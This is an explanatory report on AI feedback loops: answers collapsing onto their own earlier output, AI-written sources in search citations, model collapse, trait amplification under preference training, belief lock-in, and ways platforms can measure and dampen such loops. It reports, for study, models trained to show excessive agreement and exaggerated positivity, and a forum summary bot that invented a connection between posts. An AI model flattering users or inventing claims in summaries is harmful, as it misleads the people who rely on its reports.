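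Another possible explanation is that each article is likely to agree with whatever the model would conclude next, because it expands an answer the model had just given to the same question from mostly the same sources. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate this agreement from a preference for the model's style. If agreement is the cause, an article that a person writes after asking ChatGPT for a list of streamers could have the same effect, and software that detects AI-written text would not catch it.

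The models also exaggerated majorities. An item usually appeared in more answers than sources, out of ten each, and the number of answers that included it stopped rising once about five sources mentioned it. An item in half the sources could therefore appear in nearly every answer, and then in nearly every article based on those answers.

These simulations probably overstate how often answers would collapse on the real web, because they included no new human writing. In the Search design, the pool gained about 30 articles on one question, all written by the same model. In reality, people would keep writing about streamers as new ones became popular. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have required many more assumptions.

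Some of their other choices made collapse less likely. For example, they turned answers into articles because raw answers had led to faster collapse in early tests. The collapse rate also depended on the model. In Replace One, 69% to 80% of questions collapsed with Gemini 3 Pro, and 92% to 98% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answers that named more things at the start were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

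Druck and Smith did not test any remedies, such as filtering out AI-generated sources or asking the model for more variety. They work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose what to mention. They published their raw data, so other researchers can check the results.

### Accurate answers can hide a loss of sources

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that this kind of problem may not make a platform's answers worse, so the platform might not notice it. The three work for NAVER, which runs a South Korean search engine. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and found ten web pages for each. A small language model then wrote 20 new pages per question by combining random selections of the originals, and the researchers added these one at a time.

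By the end, 67% of the pages were AI-generated, but they made up about 80% of the top ten search results. This happened whether a standard word-matching formula or a language model ranked the pages. Answer accuracy changed little, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the formula and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

Accuracy held up as AI-generated pages displaced original ones because about 67% of the AI-generated pages contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the originals. But an accuracy test does not measure how many independent sources support an answer. Suppose eight of ten retrieved pages take a restaurant's opening hours from the same old article. If the hours change, all eight pages will be wrong, and an accuracy test run before the change would not reveal that risk.

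Accuracy tests also need questions with known answers. Questions about the best streamers or the mood of a discussion have no answer key, so a model's answers to them could lose all variety without the model failing any accuracy test.

Yu and colleagues also tested pages with deliberate factual errors. When these made up 67% of the pool, they made up 19% of the top ten results under the word-matching formula but almost none when the language model ranked the pages. This result is reassuring about crude misinformation, but fluent, mostly accurate copies had dominated the results when the same model ranked them. The experiment also did not test a complete feedback loop, because the new pages came from the original pages and not from the system's own answers.

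### How much of what AI systems cite is AI-generated?

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited sources they could read, detection software classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true figures are probably higher, because in a test the software missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion everywhere and never flagged human writing, the overall share would be about 23%.

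Druck and Smith found a much higher share of AI-generated sources for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. They used different detection software and counted text that was only partly AI-generated. Most of their questions also asked for the best product, place or person, and marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages that answer such questions. On open questions, the share was 27.5%, so it depends heavily on what people ask.

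Audits of Google's AI Overviews have also had mixed results. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that the Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited sites were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. Both findings can be true, since credible sites also publish AI-generated text. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the software flagged pages on US National Institutes of Health and United Nations sites as AI-generated.

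None of these audits can identify which model wrote a page, or whether its content came from an earlier answer to the same question. In Druck and Smith's simulations, AI-generated pages from the web received little extra attention, and the model's own articles drove the collapse. We therefore don't know how often AI systems read their own earlier output, which is the most worrying kind of source.

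### Training on generated text

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text that no longer resembles the original data, a process called *model collapse*. Druck and Smith illustrate one cause with a die. In ten rolls, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers never comes up. If someone then reweights the die to match those ten rolls, any missing number cannot come up again unless fresh data bring it back. More numbers can disappear with each further round of rolling and reweighting.

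A model could also become more slanted without losing much variety. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. A process is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They trained language models to show traits such as excessive agreement, cynicism about people or superstitious optimism. In most tests, they then trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the model with the trait, trained another fresh copy on the first copy's text, and so on. Another model rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

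The traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models trained on documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials. In chat models, growth was sensitive to small changes in the starting data. Superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues started with 24 examples of it, but faded almost to zero when they started with 26. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up replying mostly with lucky emojis.

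These results are compatible with the experiments in which small biases built up as models repeatedly rewrote the same text. In those experiments, the text moved toward the model's usual way of writing. Roe and colleagues gave their models unusual traits and began each new generation with a model that lacked them, so the same pull toward the model's usual writing would have made the traits fade.

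### When people's choices train the model

The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each generation continued from the previous one, traits grew reliably under many settings. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but their sentences became shorter. Restarting each generation from the original model mostly prevented the growth.

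Imitation copies a target, while each round of preference training pushes the model further in the same direction. Suppose a trait has a strength of 40. Perfect imitation keeps it at 40 however many times it is repeated, but preference training that adds 5 points per round raises it to 90 after ten rounds.

This is a concern for platforms that train a summarizer on which summaries readers like. Roe and colleagues list exaggerated positivity among the traits developers should watch for, and the summaries on Weibo and TripAdvisor were already more positive than the posts and reviews they described. But Roe and colleagues' test was close to a worst case because it assumed people always prefer the newest model. It also used small training sets and only 12 test questions per trait.

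*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which users choose their favorites from a generative model's output, the next generative model trains on those choices, and users' tastes also drift toward the output. If all the training data come from these choices, any item with a large enough early advantage eventually takes over completely. If enough of the data come from a fixed outside source, the loop has one stable point, whatever the users' starting tastes were.

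One test of this used an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat images became dominant instead. With 90% outside data, the ten kinds of image kept nearly equal shares whichever preference the users started with.

This experiment provides little evidence about changing tastes. The users started out wanting only airplanes or only cats, so the same image would probably have won if their tastes had stayed fixed. Varying how quickly tastes changed did not alter the basic result. The guarantee of a single stable point is also very cautious. At the experiment's settings, it covers only about one generated image for every ten billion in the training data, although 10% caused no trouble in practice.

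### Models that train on each other

Companies also train models on text from other companies' models, so a feedback loop can pass through several models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents this as a network and gives each model a factor for how much it amplifies changes in the generated data it trains on. If two models train on each other's output as well as on real data, small disturbances die out when the product of their factors is below 1. For example, a model with a factor of 1.5 can be part of a stable loop if the other has a factor of 0.5, since the product is 0.75.

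AI models that train on each other's output also become more alike, even when each has its own real data. A second AI summary would then be a less independent check on the first than it seems.

Earlier work found that training a single model on the outputs people choose brings it closer to their preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Changing the first model also changes the second, and training on the second model's output may then push the first away from what its own users want.

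### Can people and models lock in a false belief?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds people's beliefs to the loop. It proposes that models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, which makes people more confident, and that the next models learn from this greater confidence. For example, a guest might tell an AI that a hotel is noisy, later read in its summary that guests find the hotel noisy, and become more certain without having learned anything new.

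In their mathematical model, each person tries to estimate an unknown number from a series of imperfect measurements. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier estimates. The group settles on a false value if

*number of people × AI's trust in people × people's trust in the AI > 1*

A trust of 0.1 means giving another estimate a tenth of the weight that its stated confidence would justify. With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in both directions. Below the threshold, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it, confidence grows so fast that later measurements have little effect, and the group stays close to where the early measurements put it.

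This theorem proves that the final estimate will not be exactly right, but it doesn't show how large the error will be. If many people took good early measurements, the group could end up almost right and much too confident. The formula also implies that a million users would lock in a false value even if trust were only 0.002 in each direction. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, which would raise the number of users needed for lock-in.

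They also simulated 100 people with a small language model, using opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that was summarizing their views without their knowledge. On all four topics, the group moved toward one extreme. But the simulated people followed instructions about how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence, so they may have been much easier to sway than real people.

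The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

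Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. A new version that refused more political questions, for example, could make messages less varied even if it had learned nothing from users. People's messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. The study therefore supports the idea that model updates affect how people use chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence that beliefs are passing back and forth between users and models.

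### Why retrieval can act faster

A retrieval loop can complete a round as soon as somebody publishes a page and a search engine finds it. In the United Airlines case, Google News sent the first reader to the old bankruptcy article three minutes after indexing it. A retraining loop can't complete a round until the next model is released. The names of the model versions in WildChat suggest that updates came roughly three to eight months apart. At that pace, the 30 rounds of Druck and Smith's Search design would take about 8 to 20 years. A retrieval loop with one new article a day could complete them in a month.

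A single page also has much more influence in retrieval than in training. If a model reads ten sources before answering, one page makes up a tenth of what it reads, compared with a billionth if it is one of a billion training pages. One well-placed article could change the model's next answer, while changing what it learns in training would normally take many copies.

Retrieval can also affect later training data. If an answer that an AI system found by searching leads people to publish many pages repeating it, the next model may learn that answer and give it without searching.

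## How can a platform separate its own influence from outside interest?

A platform cannot tell how many posts its summary caused just by counting posts. If a topic has settled at 1,000 posts per round, outside interest could account for all of them, or for only 100 if the feedback strength is 0.9. Reading the posts doesn't help much, because someone who quotes the summary might have posted anyway, and someone who never mentions it may have found the topic there. The platform needs to know what would have happened without the summary, and the most direct way to find out is to withhold it from some people at random.

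### Holdouts

Suppose 6 in every 1,000 people who see a summary go on to post about the topic, compared with 4 in every 1,000 people in the holdout. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about 4 of the 6 would have posted anyway. The summary accounts for the other 2, a third of the exposed group's posts. If the summary reported 10,000 posts and a million people saw it, it caused about 2,000 more posts, which gives a feedback strength of 0.2 (2,000 / 10,000).

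Because few people post, the groups have to be large. With 1,000 people in each, a difference of two posts could easily be due to chance. A platform would need about 20,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two posts per 1,000 people.

The Washington Post ran a holdout test in late 2024, before it launched AI answers in its site search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results for 37,561 readers over 38 days. About 11,000 of them saw AI answers above the usual search results, and the rest saw only the usual results. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29% more, so they opened 6% more articles in total.

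If the newspaper also summarized what its readers were searching for, those extra searches would become part of the signal. Without a holdout, an editor could mistake them for growing interest in the news. The experiment measured the effect on searching and reading but did not track what readers went on to post.

### When the holdout group reads the exposed group's posts

People in a holdout don't see the summary, but they still see posts by people who did. This is called *spillover*, and it usually makes the summary's effect look too small. In the example above, suppose one of the 4 posts per 1,000 in the holdout was a reply to someone who had read the summary. Outside interest is then only 3 per 1,000, and the summary accounts for half of the exposed group's posts instead of a third.

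Spillover can be much larger than this. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test twice on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The test changed the video ranking and the sharing menu to encourage sharing. When the researchers randomized individual users, the changes appeared to increase sharing by 7.8%. When they randomized clusters of users who often interacted, the increase was 26.6%.

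The clusters made a difference because people who receive a video often share one in return. With individual randomization, half of the shares between people in the experiment crossed from one group to the other, so the comparison group also became more active. With clusters, only about 10% did. The estimate of 26.6% may still be too low, since fewer than half of all shares on Kuaishou stayed within a cluster. Many of the remaining shares presumably went to people outside the experiment, who did not have the new features.

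Randomizing clusters makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster behave alike and so provide less independent evidence. Min and colleagues recovered much of the lost precision by adjusting for how people had behaved before the experiment. For one measure of whether users kept returning, the adjustment reduced the variance of the estimate by 94%.

A platform could also randomize by region, which keeps most conversations about local news within one group. This works less well for a joke that spreads across a whole country, and there are far fewer regions than users. The platform could instead alternate between showing summaries to everyone and showing them to no one. But a summary's effects continue after it disappears, so a short break would not reveal outside interest.

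Randomizing by topic is probably best for a summary loop. If the platform withholds a topic's summary from everyone, nobody can pass on its contents. This design also captures effects that build up over many rounds. If similar topics settle at 200 posts with summaries and 100 without them, the feedback strength is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

However, topics compete for attention. Suppose two topics would each have had 100 posts, and a summary of one draws 10 posts away from the other. The platform then sees 110 posts against 90. The difference of 20 is twice the summary's effect on its own topic, and total activity hasn't changed. The platform can reduce this problem by comparing topics with different audiences.

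### Estimating feedback from three rounds

Hardt shows that a platform can estimate feedback without a holdout if outside interest and feedback strength both stay constant. Suppose a topic has 100, 150 and 175 posts in successive rounds. In the linear model, outside interest adds the same amount each time, so it cancels out when we subtract one round from the next. Each change is therefore *g* times the previous one:

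*g* = (175 − 150)/(150 − 100) = 0.5

*a* = 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100

The platform can now calculate that the topic will settle at 200 posts before it does. The method also works when activity keeps growing instead of settling. Counts of 100, 210 and 331 give a *g* of 1.1, so the platform could detect this growth after only two updates.

But the estimate can be badly wrong if news changes outside interest between rounds. In the table, the true feedback strength is always 0.5 and outside interest starts at 100. Only outside interest in the last round differs.

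| Outside interest in the last round | Posts in the three rounds | Estimated *g* | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 150, 175 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 125 | 100, 150, 200 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 75 | 100, 150, 150 | 0 | 150 |

If news prompts 25 extra posts, a feedback loop that would settle looks as if it is about to grow out of control. If outside interest falls by 25 posts instead, the feedback seems to disappear. Hardt acknowledges that the method no longer isolates feedback when outside interest varies over time.

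Random variation can also distort the estimate. If people post independently, a count that averages 175 typically varies by about 13, and 13 extra posts in the last round would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.76. Hardt's general formula reduces this error by combining many topics, provided they all have the same feedback strength. It would not remove the effect of an event, such as an election, that changes interest in many topics at once.

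*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that standard software for detecting unexpected changes in data also can't tell whether a model caused a change, and it introduces a detector designed to do so. Its tests included three datasets with artificially added feedback, and results on such data are weaker evidence than detecting feedback on a live platform.

### Using news to measure the platform's influence

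A platform can also use unpredictable news to estimate its influence from ordinary records. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how to do this if the news changes what people do and the platform responds to those changes. The method generally requires such changes in at least two successive periods.

Suppose two topics each have 200 posts today, but one had 100 yesterday and the other had 300. A trending list that counts both days will rank the second topic higher. If the second topic gets more posts than the first tomorrow, its higher rank could be the reason, because both had the same activity today.

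This comparison assumes that yesterday's activity affects tomorrow's only through today's activity and the list. That is doubtful for news, since a topic that fell from 300 posts to 200 may be fading while one that rose from 100 to 200 may still be growing. The comparison would then underestimate the list's influence. The method could be useful when a platform refuses to run an experiment, but a holdout requires fewer assumptions.

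### Exposure logs and weighting

Even without a formal holdout, some people see a summary and others don't. To compare them, a platform needs an *exposure log*, a record of who saw which summary and when. Without one, researchers may have to average the two groups together. If summaries reduce clicks by 40% but appear on half of searches, clicks fall by only 20% overall. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) acknowledges that incomplete exposure probably weakened its estimates of how Google's AI Overviews affect visits to Wikipedia.

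The log should also record the probability that each person would see the summary, called the *propensity*. Suppose a platform has 10,000 basketball fans and 10,000 other users. It shows a basketball summary to a random 80% of the fans and 20% of the others. *Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each group's posts by the probability of being in that group:

| Group | People | Posts | Probability | Weighted posts |
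|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans who saw the summary | 8,000 | 240 | 0.8 | 300 |
| Others who saw it | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Fans who didn't see it | 2,000 | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Others who didn't see it | 8,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 50 |

By the weighted estimates, the summary increased posting by 60%, from 250 posts if none of the 20,000 people had seen it to 400 if all of them had. A simple comparison overstates the effect because most of the people who saw the summary were fans, who post more about basketball anyway. The 10,000 people who saw it wrote 260 posts, more than three times the 80 written by the 10,000 who didn't.

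Weighting fails if some people never see the summary. If the platform never shows it to non-fans, their probability of seeing it is zero, and weighting would require dividing by zero. The platform has no record of how non-fans would react, so it can estimate the effect only on fans. The same problem arises if a platform always summarizes its most popular topics, because it never observes how much interest they would attract without a summary.

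Many platforms choose what to show by a fixed rule instead of at random, which often leaves nothing to compare against. If a trending list includes every topic with more than 250 posts, there are no unlisted topics of that size. The platform could fix this by randomly leaving out a small share of topics that qualify and including a few that don't. The share can't be too small, because if only one qualifying topic in 1,000 is left out, each post about it counts as 1,000 posts in the estimate, and a single post could change the result.

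Weighting also doesn't correct for spillover, and it requires accurate probabilities. At the Washington Post, for example, the share of readers assigned to AI answers varied from day to day. The US presidential election fell within the experiment, so a comparison that ignored these changes could mix the effect of the answers with that of election news.

### Performative power

Researchers and regulators outside a company usually cannot run a holdout or see an exposure log. They may also want to know how much influence a platform could have, as well as how much it has now. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

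*performative power = the largest average change in people's behavior that the platform could cause by any action open to it*

The average counts the size of each person's change, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Measuring any one action gives a lower limit on performative power, because another action might have a larger effect. If withholding a summary reduces posting by 2 posts per 1,000 people, the platform's performative power over posting is at least 0.002 posts per person.

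Performative power differs from feedback strength. A search engine may have great power over which pages people visit, but the loop will be weak if those visits rarely lead anyone to write a new page.

### How outsiders measured Google's influence

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a search engine's performative power without the company's cooperation. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used from September 2023 to January 2024. Each time a volunteer searched on Google, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped two of the top three, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Repeated searches got the same arrangement, so the results did not visibly jump around.

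The volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. They clicked on Google's first result 43% of the time when it stayed at the top, 24% of the time when the extension moved it down one place, and about 16% of the time when it moved down two.

Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks alone could therefore find support for several different rankings, which is how lock-in can happen. But Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than other results did when they were placed there, so people were also responding to the results themselves.

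An antitrust case motivated the research: the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service. On searches with a shopping box, moving the first result down one place, together with the box and advertisements, reduced its clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how to translate such figures into a website's total traffic. Suppose 80% of a website's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and a demotion reduces those clicks by about 53%. Google can then redirect about 30% of the site's visitors.

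The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to all Google users. The experiment is still strong evidence that position itself affects clicks, because the extension chose each arrangement at random.

### Applying the method to AI summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a similar extension to study AI summaries in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. For two weeks in early 2026, the extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people in the United States, while 396 others used Google as usual. It also recorded when a hidden Overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

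Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search with the Overview and 0.61 times without it. On searches with no Overview to hide, the two groups clicked at similar rates. More than 95% of participants did not notice a change or were unsure. Hiding the Overviews did not affect how often people searched, whereas the AI answers at the Washington Post did.

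The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, which reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference. Google chose the positions, so this contrast could partly reflect the kinds of questions that get an Overview at the top. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen gave a slightly larger overall reduction of 39.8%.

Researchers who only observe browsing can't be sure what causes such a difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults and found that Overviews were associated with fewer clicks. But Google might show Overviews mainly for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen could check for this bias only because their experiment randomly hid some Overviews, and their data suggest that it is small. Among people who used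 Google as usual, the difference in clicks between searches with and without an Overview was 0.25, almost the same as the effect in the experiment.

A similar extension could hide summaries on X or Weibo and record what people post. It would need many more participants, because people post much less often than they click, although following each person across many topics would reduce the number needed. It also could not change what people see in a mobile app. Hiding summaries from a few hundred people would have almost no effect on what everyone else posts, so researchers could measure individual reactions but not the whole loop.

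### What researchers need from platforms

Besides a holdout and successive versions of each summary with their source posts, researchers would need other records from the platform to measure the whole loop:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Who saw each version, where on the page, and with what probability | Compare similar people and apply the right weights |
| Replies and shares between exposed and holdout groups | Check for spillover |
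| Dates of changes to the ranking or summarizing software | Avoid mistaking a software change for a change in interest |

Outsiders can collect some of this data. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that records searches, the order of results, the text of AI summaries and what people do next, with timestamps. But an extension can't record the probability that a summary would appear or the posts in the model's input.

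If platforms object that sharing such records would violate users' privacy, researchers could still make many of these measurements from group totals alone, such as how many people saw a summary and how many of them posted. Even data on individual clicks can be useful without much personal information, as with Powermeter, which never stored what people searched for or which websites they visited.

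## Which design changes weaken a harmful loop, and at what cost?

No study has tested a remedy on a complete summary loop. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and experiments on single steps of the loop, so much of what follows is inference. The table lists the main options.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count reactions for less | How the platform measures activity | Theory and simulations |
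| Filter out the system's own text | What the model reads | Tests of detectors, but not of their effect on a loop |
| Average or shrink the reported figures | The summary | Theory |
| Update less often, or start later | Timing | Theory |
| Phase in the display gradually | Display | Theory |
| Read more posts, or quote them | Selection and writing | Inferred from measurements on Weibo |
| Put the summary after its sources | Display | Experiments on readers |
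| Show how opinion divides | The summary | One experiment on readers |
| Hold serious claims for human review | Publication | Past practice |
| Withdraw the feature | The whole loop | Past practice |

### Counting reactions for less

A topic with an outside interest of 100 posts per round and a feedback strength of 0.9 would settle at 1,000 posts. If the platform counts each post that the summary caused as 0.4 of a post, the effective feedback strength falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the reported count settles at about 156. People actually write about 241 posts per round, 100 from outside interest and 141 because of the summary. Discounting can also stop a runaway loop. When the feedback strength *g* is 1.1, any weight below about 0.91 stops it.

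The platform can't easily tell which posts the summary caused. If it recognizes only half of them, it counts the average reaction as 0.7 of a post, and the reported count settles at 270.

A holdout lets designers correct for a summary's direct effect without judging which posts the summary caused. In the earlier example, people who saw a summary wrote 6 posts per 1,000, and people in the holdout wrote 4. Counting each post from the first group as two thirds of a post removes that effect.

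Ensign and colleagues used the same principle to correct police records, discarding more of the crimes that officers found in the areas they visited most. They note that giving those records less weight would also work, as it does in surveys that reach some people more often than others. Their method filters incoming data, so they could apply it to PredPol without changing the program, and a platform could put a similar filter in front of an existing trending algorithm. But they warn that the correction might fail if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, 2022) presents a correction that adjusts for a recommender's own predictions of what users like. The evidence for both methods comes from simulations.

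A platform should apply the discount when it ranks a topic, but not when it checks the summary's facts. Someone who replies "this is a joke" to a false headline is reacting to the summary. If that post counts for less in the ranking, corrections are less likely to keep a false story on the list. But the error becomes harder to fix if the post also counts for less when the model writes the next version.

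### Filtering out the system's own text

A platform can also try to keep AI-written text out of the model's input. Detectors now recognize long AI-written texts very well. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detection on about 36,000 documents averaging roughly 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with one of the best general-purpose models and $376 with a commercial detector.

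A filter that misses 3% of AI-written pages may still fail to prevent a collapse if a single page can start one, as happened in Druck and Smith's simulations. If 30 AI-written pages on a question each have a 3% chance of getting past the filter, there is a 60% chance that at least one will.

A filter for AI writing also misses articles that people write themselves from a chatbot's answer, though models may be getting better at detecting these. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas. When people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas in 98% of cases, while other leading closed models did so in only 30% to 80%. A list of recommendations probably offers fewer clues than a story. In another test, two models correctly identified which company's model had written a text for 98% of texts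 by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. A platform could use this ability to remove pages written by its own model, which drove the collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations, and keep other AI-written pages.

Social media posts are much harder to classify because they are short. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). With a threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of 200-token human texts, one detector wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human texts. Setting a separate threshold for each length fixed this increase in errors, but no detector caught as many as 80% of the AI-generated texts at any length.

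Zhou and Zhan (2026) found in *CrisisFake* that 14 detector setups did about as well as guessing on short disaster posts. At a setting meant to keep false alarms rare, the best one caught 3.6% of the AI-generated posts. A detector they adapted to disaster posts did better but relied heavily on superficial features such as hashtags and length.

Detectors can make systematic mistakes on web pages too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false positives clustered within websites, apparently because page templates triggered them. A filter could therefore exclude an entire human-written site.

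Yu and colleagues propose screening pages before they enter a search index, so the system would check each page once instead of every time it answers a question. They also suggest tracking where a page's claims come from. They did not test either idea.

### Labels and watermarks

If AI systems marked their own output, platforms would have less need to guess which content is AI-generated. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain their scope. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)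 describes a voluntary code that recommends several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata.

These marks help most when a page reaches the search index unchanged. Metadata can easily disappear when someone copies text into a post, and editing can weaken a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text. If a reader repeats a summary's claim from memory, the new text carries no mark.

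### How Discourse tried to keep its summaries quiet

Discourse, which makes forum software, has a simpler version of the problem because it knows which text its AI wrote. Three times a day, a bot on the company's own forum posts a summary of the previous 24 hours. The introduction to *Daily Summary (5am UTC)* warns readers that the summaries probably contain a few lies.

Each topic on the forum lists other topics that link to it. In January 2024, van Leeuwen (2024) complained in *Daily Summary Feedback* that the summaries were "polluting" these lists. A link normally suggests that somebody found two topics related, but a link from a summary only meant that the bot had mentioned the topic. The bot's links and mentions also sent people notifications, which could draw them back to a topic that no person had just discussed.

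To prevent this, the forum wrote people's names without the @ sign that triggers a notification, and added "?silent=true" to the bot's links. This didn't always work. Moin reported an unwanted notification in June 2025, and another user received one that November. Users eventually suspected the problem came from links that combined the silent setting with a pointer to a section of a page. Someone replied in the same thread that this was a bug and promised to fix it.

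One link that caused a notification was also misleading. It led to a guide that the summary had associated with a user's add-on, and the user objected to "a connection that never existed". If the software records such a link like any other, the invented connection becomes part of the forum's data. Discourse could at least exclude everything the bot posts, but X would also have to deal with people repeating Grok's claims in their own words.

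### Averaging and shrinking

A platform can change how strongly each summary responds to its input, rather than changing the input itself. It can publish the average of the last reported figure and the new measurement, which multiplies the distance from the stable point by (1 + *g*)/2 each round instead of *g*. It can also use shrinkage, for example by reporting only half of the measured activity, which multiplies the distance by *g*/2. The loop settles if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

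| Feedback strength | With averaging | Reporting half |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Averaging works well when people overreact in the opposite direction. With a *g* of −1.5 and an outside interest of 100, the stable point is 40. If the platform reports 60, the next counts are 10 and 85, and the swings keep growing. With averaging, it reports 35, then 41, then 40.

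But averaging cannot stop positive runaway. When *g* is above 1, the new measurement is farther from the stable point than the last report was, so the average of the two is also farther away. Giving the new measurement less weight slows the growth but never reverses it.

Shrinkage can fix both problems, as the table shows, but the platform then knowingly reports too little. In retraining, the penalty that produces shrinkage also adds to the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires.

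Averaging makes summaries slower to reflect real changes. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and outside interest suddenly doubles. With averaging, the reported figure takes about eight updates to get 90% of the way to its new level, compared with three or four without it. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) tests averaging over different numbers of past deployments, using partly simulated data on credit scoring and ride-sharing. Its setup is closer to retraining a ranking model than to writing a summary.

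Text can't be averaged exactly as numbers can. A platform could instead write two drafts of a summary from separate samples of posts and publish only the claims that appear in both. This would remove many claims that depend on one odd post, but a joke that thousands of people had copied would probably get into both drafts.

### Waiting

Updating less often slows a positive loop without changing whether it settles. With a *g* of 1.1, activity rises from 100 posts per round to 6,400 in 20 rounds. That takes less than a day with hourly updates and almost three weeks with daily ones. Many news topics would be over by then, so the delay might be enough to protect them. It would protect a hotel less, because hotel reviews accumulate for years.

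Long gaps between updates also leave errors uncorrected for longer and give more people time to react to each version, which may increase the feedback per round. Brown and colleagues analyzed a "lazier" form of retraining and found that it also reaches an equilibrium only under certain conditions.

Waiting before the *first* summary allows posts from that period to measure outside interest directly, because nobody has seen a summary yet. Waiting longer also provides more of these independent posts, so lock-in is less likely to depend on a few early ones, just as starting with more balls made the urn less sensitive to luck.

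One online community already does something similar by revealing the majority's verdict on a discussion only after 18 hours. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) examined 4,695 of its threads and found no meaningful change in average sentiment after the verdict appeared. Comparing comments before and after the verdict cannot show what effect an earlier verdict would have had.

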